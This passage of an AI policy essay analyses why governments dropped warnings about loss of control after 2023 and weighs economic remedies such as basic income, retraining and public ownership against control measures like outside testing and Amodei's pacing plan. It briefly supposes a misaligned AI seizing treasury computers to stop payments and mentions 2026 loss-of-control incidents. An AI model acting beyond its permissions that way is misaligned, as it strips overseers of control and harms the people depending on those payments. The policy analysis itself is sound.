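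Some governments also sought to reduce AI regulation or promote the technology. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI within hours of von der Leyen's promise in Paris to cut bureaucracy. Japan passed a law to promote AI. The Trump administration wanted a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but Congress rejected it.

The retreat was real in international diplomacy but much less complete in law, because a country can stop endorsing a warning overnight, while repealing a statute takes votes. Laws passed in 2024 also reflect arguments from 2023, and the growth-minded summits may still affect later legislation.

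### Why this pattern?

A good account has to explain why warnings about loss of control faded after 2023, why support for people who lose their jobs never replaced those warnings, and why some leaders returned to the subject of control in late 2026. Most popular accounts explain only one or two of these.

Officials may simply respond to harms they can measure. That would help explain why they lost interest in extinction, for which no ministry has statistics. Governments do measure unemployment every month, but AI's measured effects on jobs have so far been small and disputed, which may be why they have done little about it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the losers may not yet be numerous or settled enough to organise politically. If they are right, the 2.3 per cent for compensation should rise quickly once layoffs become visible, so this is one of the few explanations that the next few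 years could refute. It also fits the events of 2026, when documented incidents meant that loss of control was no longer purely hypothetical.

Existing ministries and laws matter too. The MIT team thought that documents might cover the risks that match established legal concepts, and its results fit that explanation. Privacy and security already have regulators and agencies, and lawyers know how to write a transparency requirement, but no department is responsible for the concentration of AI power. The explanation works less well for jobs, because every rich country has a labour ministry and a benefits system. It also doesn't work for loss of control in 2023, when Britain and the United States created new institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release. Governments can ignore a problem more easily when no institution is responsible for it, but they can create an institution when they are alarmed.

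Short electoral terms are a weaker explanation than they sound. Voters rarely reward prevention, as Leigh observed, but elections were just as frequent in 2023, when politicians were willing to warn of catastrophe, so their frequency can't explain the change since then. China's leaders also signed the New Delhi text, though they don't face competitive elections. The gap between governing and opposition parties is a more promising explanation. Ministers have to answer for growth and public services, and they may come to like AI because they need it to succeed.

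The evidence for industry influence is stronger, particularly in France. The French government had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million to build such models. Kraus quotes one of its co-founders, the former digital affairs minister Cédric O, warning that the law "could kill Mistral". The reversal came a year before Americans re-elected Trump, so Trump's influence can't explain it. Lobbying might, though France's president already wanted a national AI champion and may have needed little persuading.

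AI companies in the United States have not all asked for the same policies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) notes that Trump announced the force shortly after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. They may have shaped it, but Anthropic's Amodei had spent September calling for a slowdown. Vance had argued in Paris that big companies demanding strict safety rules may be trying to keep out competitors. Even a government that followed the industry's wishes would have had to choose between companies that wanted opposite things.

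Rivalry between states fits the timing in Washington and Europe better than any of these. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, and American stock markets fell sharply. French, German and Italian officials had already spoken of a "global race", NATO wants to win such a race, and Trump treated AI as a contest with a single winner in his UN speech. Governments that see AI as a race have an obvious reason to speak less about its dangers. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since the United States and China were already competing over advanced chips when they both signed at Bletchley Park. It also explains little about the dozens of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration and have no prospect of building a frontier model. They wanted access to AI, and fear of exclusion explains their position better than fear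 of China or America.

The change of American government strengthened both of these. Kraus names the Trump administration as the main cause of the shift in 2025, and the United States went from sponsoring safety agreements to attacking them. Some other governments went along to avoid tariffs or a quarrel, and others were already moving in that direction. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, which consisted almost wholly of voluntary promises and contained nothing that an administration opposed to global rules would object to.

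Critics of AI policy tend to leave out a plausible explanation, that officials considered the danger of extinction and rightly judged it small. In 2023 many people expected trouble from models only slightly better than GPT-4, and the trouble they feared most didn't come. Three years without a catastrophe is some evidence that the danger is small, and a government with hospitals to run can reasonably give a remote danger low priority. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, seems to have shared this view in Paris, where he said that nobody but humans holds the key to our shared future.

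But governments warned about loss of control when AI was weak and stopped as it became much stronger. Someone following the technical evidence would be unlikely to do that. The British institute, whose staff are paid to study the question, reached a more worried conclusion in 2026 than any of the politicians who signed in New Delhi. And even if officials were right that extinction is very unlikely, that wouldn't explain why they did so little about job losses, which most of them think quite possible.

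The governments may also have judged correctly in February 2026, given what they knew, and had good reason to reconsider after the summer's incidents. Burnham's speech looks like an example of such reconsideration. None of the four declarations contains an estimate of how likely a loss of control is, so a reader can't tell whether the governments that stopped mentioning it had weighed the danger and found it small, or had only found it inconvenient to discuss.

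## Would remedies for economic disruption also keep humans in control?

Most remedies for economic disruption give people money or help them find work, while most remedies for loss of control act on AI systems or on whoever owns and commands them. The table shows which of four problems each of seven proposals could help with.

| Remedy | Lost income | Lost bargaining power | Power concentration | Misaligned systems |
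|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, while other work exists | Yes, while other work exists | No | No |
| Basic income | Yes | A little, while employers still need people | No | No |
| Public ownership of AI profits | Yes | Partly, if people can enforce their rights | Partly, depending on who votes the shares | No |
| Taxes on automation | Yes, if the money goes to people | For a while | Slightly | No |
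| Jobs reserved for humans | Only for those who hold the jobs | Yes, in the jobs that keep rulers in check | Yes | Partly, if a person can stop the system |
| Outside testing | No | No | Only if testers look for it | Yes, as far as the tests work |
| Limits on training | No, but they may delay the loss | No, but they may delay the loss | It depends on who sets the limits | Partly, by giving researchers time |

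### Keeping people in work

Suppose a government pays for a bookkeeper to spend two years training as a nurse. Retraining restores her income and also her bargaining power, because her new employer can't easily do without her. It fails if AI can do a nurse's work before she qualifies, or if so many other people retrain as nurses that nurses' pay collapses.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests training grants, wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He accepts that such schemes are inefficient, but expects productivity gains to offset much of the cost. He thinks they are mainly useful for giving society time to work out how people should live if AI does most of the work.

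A tax incentive can protect a worker's pay without protecting her power. If a clerk costs her employer $60,000 a year and AI could do her work for $40,000, a tax credit of $20,000 removes the firm's reason to replace her. If the AI's price falls to $5,000, the credit has to rise to $55,000. She keeps her job in both cases, but her employer could replace her at no extra cost if she went on strike.

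A tax on automation closes the same gap by making the AI more expensive. A $20,000 tax on using the AI would also make the clerk worth keeping, and firms that automated anyway would pay for other people's support. Deciding what to tax is difficult, since a spreadsheet also replaces clerks, and firms might move the work abroad. Firms would pay the same tax on a misaligned system as on a safe one, so the tax would make AI safer only by slowing its spread.

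### What would a basic income cost?

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. For a payment of $12,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans, the cost is

$12,000 × 340 million = $4.08 trillion a year

or about 13 per cent of US output, which is roughly $31 trillion.

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. In an economy the size of today's, output would rise to about $41 trillion, and the part that doesn't go to workers would rise from $12.4 trillion to $22.5 trillion. Treat the whole increase of $10.1 trillion as AI profits, which is generous, because some of it would go on replacing worn-out machines. If the public received 30 per cent of those profits through taxes or shares, it would have

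0.30 × $10.1 trillion = $3.03 trillion a year

That comes to about $8,900 a person. Paying the full $12,000 would take 40 per cent of the profits.

In the scenario where AI changes the economy only modestly, output is 1.6 per cent higher, or about $500 billion. Even if the public took all of that, it would cover less than an eighth of the cost of a basic income. AI profits can therefore pay for a basic income only after AI has transformed the economy, and people who lose their jobs before then need another source of money.

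Supporting only the unemployed would be much cheaper. They number about 20 million in the extreme scenario, and paying each $40,000 would cost $800 billion. But officials would have to decide who qualified, and fewer voters would have a personal reason to defend the scheme.

### Who could stop the payments?

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend's funding. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend, like other spending, needed the legislature's approval. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised full payments, but legislators kept paying less than the old formula required.

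Alaskans had chosen those legislators too, and the state had a budget to balance, so this was ordinary democratic politics. Still, a single veto halved a payment that people had received for more than thirty years, even though they had jobs, votes and working courts.

If nobody needed their labour, citizens could not strike against a cut to their benefits. Force would be of little use against automated soldiers, so they would have to rely on votes. Votes count only if the losing side leaves office and officials obey the courts, and that depends on whom the police and the army obey.

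A legislature could repeal a basic income, and a president with an obedient automated army could stop the payments illegally. An AI company could demand lower taxes by threatening to withdraw the systems the government runs on. A misaligned AI that controlled the treasury's computers could stop the payments without anyone's permission. A larger basic income would not protect people against any of these actions.

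Measures that would protect the payments have little to do with economics. Amodei proposes several in the same essay, in a chapter on civil liberties. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country. He would also guarantee anyone facing hostile government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A man whose payments had stopped could then challenge the decision with legal advice as good as the state's. A determined ruler might ignore all these rules, but that would be harder if judges could disable his weapons.

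### Owning the machines

Public ownership gives people a share in the AI companies that generate the money, not just payments. A government can hold the shares in a national fund, like the one in which Norway invests its oil money, or put them into an account for each citizen. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts as one way to provide long-term support.

Ownership gives people some influence over AI only if it comes with rights they can enforce, such as the right to sue for a missing dividend and to vote against a company's directors. A citizen who receives whatever a fund's managers decide to pay out is in much the same position as someone on a basic income.

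A drawback of a national fund is that somebody must vote its shares. If the fund held 30 per cent of every AI company and ministers voted its shares, they would gain a great deal of influence over the technology someone would need to stage a coup. Individual accounts avoid this, but people can sell what they own. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling would prevent that, but a poor family then couldn't use the asset in an emergency.

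Public ownership wouldn't make the AI itself any safer, and could make voters less willing to restrain it. If a regulator held back a model for 90 days and this cost its owners $40 billion, a public that owned 30 per cent would lose $12 billion. Most people would probably accept that loss, which is only about $35 a person. They might be less willing to accept a permanent ban on AI systems if they relied on income from those systems to pay their rent.

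### Jobs that only people may do

Jess Whittlestone has suggested reserving some categories of job for humans. This is one of the few labour policies that directly addresses human control, at least if the reserved jobs include soldiers, judges and tax officials. It would do little to protect employment overall, because soldiers, police officers and judges make up only one or two per cent of the American workforce.

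The people in these jobs also need time to think. A judge who signs 400 AI-written rulings in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one. The judge's consent would be meaningful only if the law limited the number of cases or required judges to work out their own reasons, and either rule would make courts slower and more expensive.

Amodei's ban on using autonomous weapons at home would in effect reserve armed policing for humans. But he thinks democracies may need such weapons against foreign armies. A ruler could then turn them on his own country, so the judges' power to switch them off matters more than the ban.

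### Amodei's plan for a law

Outside testing and limits on training act on AI systems directly. Amodei combines them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, as an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five parts:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the dangers of a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
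2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, internal use or training itself if the risk was unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access" and check their safety practices.
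4. *A speed limit.* Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. *Pacing.* The law would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The strongest remedy is the power to block training. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares it to a licence to train. He reports that Amodei had considered capping the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers capability thresholds. A company whose model passed a threshold could not continue until its safety and security caught up. Thresholds would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, whereas a cap on computing power would restrict careful and careless companies equally.

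The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to prevent the runaway form of recursive self-improvement. A company that takes four months to build each generation of AI builds three a year. If it had to wait three months before starting the next generation, it would build fewer than two. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. But Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* reports that Amodei calls such steps experiments, and the company could abandon them if a rival got ahead. Amodei wants a law for the same reason. According to Stanton, he argues that a single company acting unsafely could endanger everyone, even if all the others behaved safely.

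OpenAI took a different approach the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report their warning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people were far from understanding it. If that is right, a model could pass every test for misalignment and still be too powerful to build safely. But Parekh points out that OpenAI named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

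Some people who fear loss of control consider Amodei's plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't lead China by that many years, so Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. Lifland would resume development if negotiations failed and China was determined to race, so the two disagree mainly about what to try first.

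The plan is also far from becoming law. Leicht (2026) had complained less than two weeks earlier, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to do it. Amodei's essay answers part of that complaint, but somebody still has to devise tests that measure capability and safety well enough for a court to uphold a ban. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto it.

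### Is it regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. David Sacks thinks Amodei's plan is an obvious case. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that build many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 per cent of a company's $50 billion revenue but all of a start-up's $50 million revenue.

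Parekh reports that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, most of which can afford to comply, so the start-up would be exempt. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a good reason to worry about small models, but it doesn't help defend this plan, because a law that exempted them would miss that danger and one that covered them would impose the costs Sacks complains about.

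Sacks has partly accepted the case for a narrow law. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October he wrote that some ideas in an earlier draft bill from Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The draft counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks objected that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and he was right about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halved every year, a training run that cost $50 million today would cost about $1.6 million in five years. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by defining the frontier by what models can do.

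Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, criticized the same draft from the opposite direction and thought it conceded too much. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become policy.

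Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Delaying a model costs money in a race where a few months matter. But Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, so investors don't seem to have expected it to hurt the company. They may have thought the rules would hold back competitors, or that a more careful company was less likely to cause a disaster. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect the public, just as aviation safety rules benefit established airlines and prevent crashes.

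Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and he thinks the alarm is "becoming a panic". His approach avoids burdening start-ups but doesn't address Amodei's point about the one company that defects.

### What the plan leaves out

None of the five principles deals with jobs, wages or the ownership of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The restriction is sensible, because if the government could ban any model that threatened somebody's job, every profession would have a reason to lobby for protection. But it also means that a model could pass every test even if it would put two million people out of work.

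If Congress passed only the safety law, it would still have to deal with lost income, falling wages and the growing wealth of AI's owners. The 90-day waiting period might help slightly by slowing automation, but it would do little for someone retraining on a two-year nursing course. Amodei doesn't claim that the law would solve these economic problems. In September he listed loss of control, misuse and "serious economic disruption" as separate risks, and he proposes remedies for the economic one in the other essay.

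### Remedies that help or hinder one another

Enforceable rights to a share of AI profits would address both the economic and the political risks, because they would provide income and could spread power. Judicial control of automated weapons would protect elections and any payments that depend on them. Embedded evaluators could help with the political danger as well as the technical one if the law required them to look for hidden loyalties and check who was using the most powerful unreleased models.

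Economic remedies and human control conflict most clearly over faster adoption of AI. Faster adoption raises growth, which pays for basic income and retraining. It also displaces workers sooner and puts AI into ministries, banks and power grids before anyone has studied it for long. By the time a tester found a serious flaw, switching the system off might also stop benefits payments. A government could reduce the conflict by encouraging hospitals and small firms to adopt well-tested models while holding back the most powerful new ones. That would give up some growth, but probably not most of it, since many organisations still make little use of the models they already have.

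Competition policy creates another conflict. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and breaking up a dominant company would serve the same purpose. But it would also increase the number of frontier companies that might ignore the rules. If each company had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one did would be 14 per cent with three companies and 40 per cent with ten. People who worry mainly about misalignment might therefore prefer three closely inspected companies, even though those more worried about tyranny would prefer ten.

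The power to block training has a similar drawback, because an official could use it against a political opponent's model as well as a dangerous one. Amodei would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Courts would have to enforce that process, so the safety law also depends on the political protections.

Officials can miss these gaps because the way they describe the risk determines what they count as success. A labour minister could truthfully report that everyone received $12,000 a year, and a safety regulator could truthfully report that every model had passed its tests. Neither would have had a reason to record that a dozen people owned the AI companies, or that one of those owners controlled the police robots.
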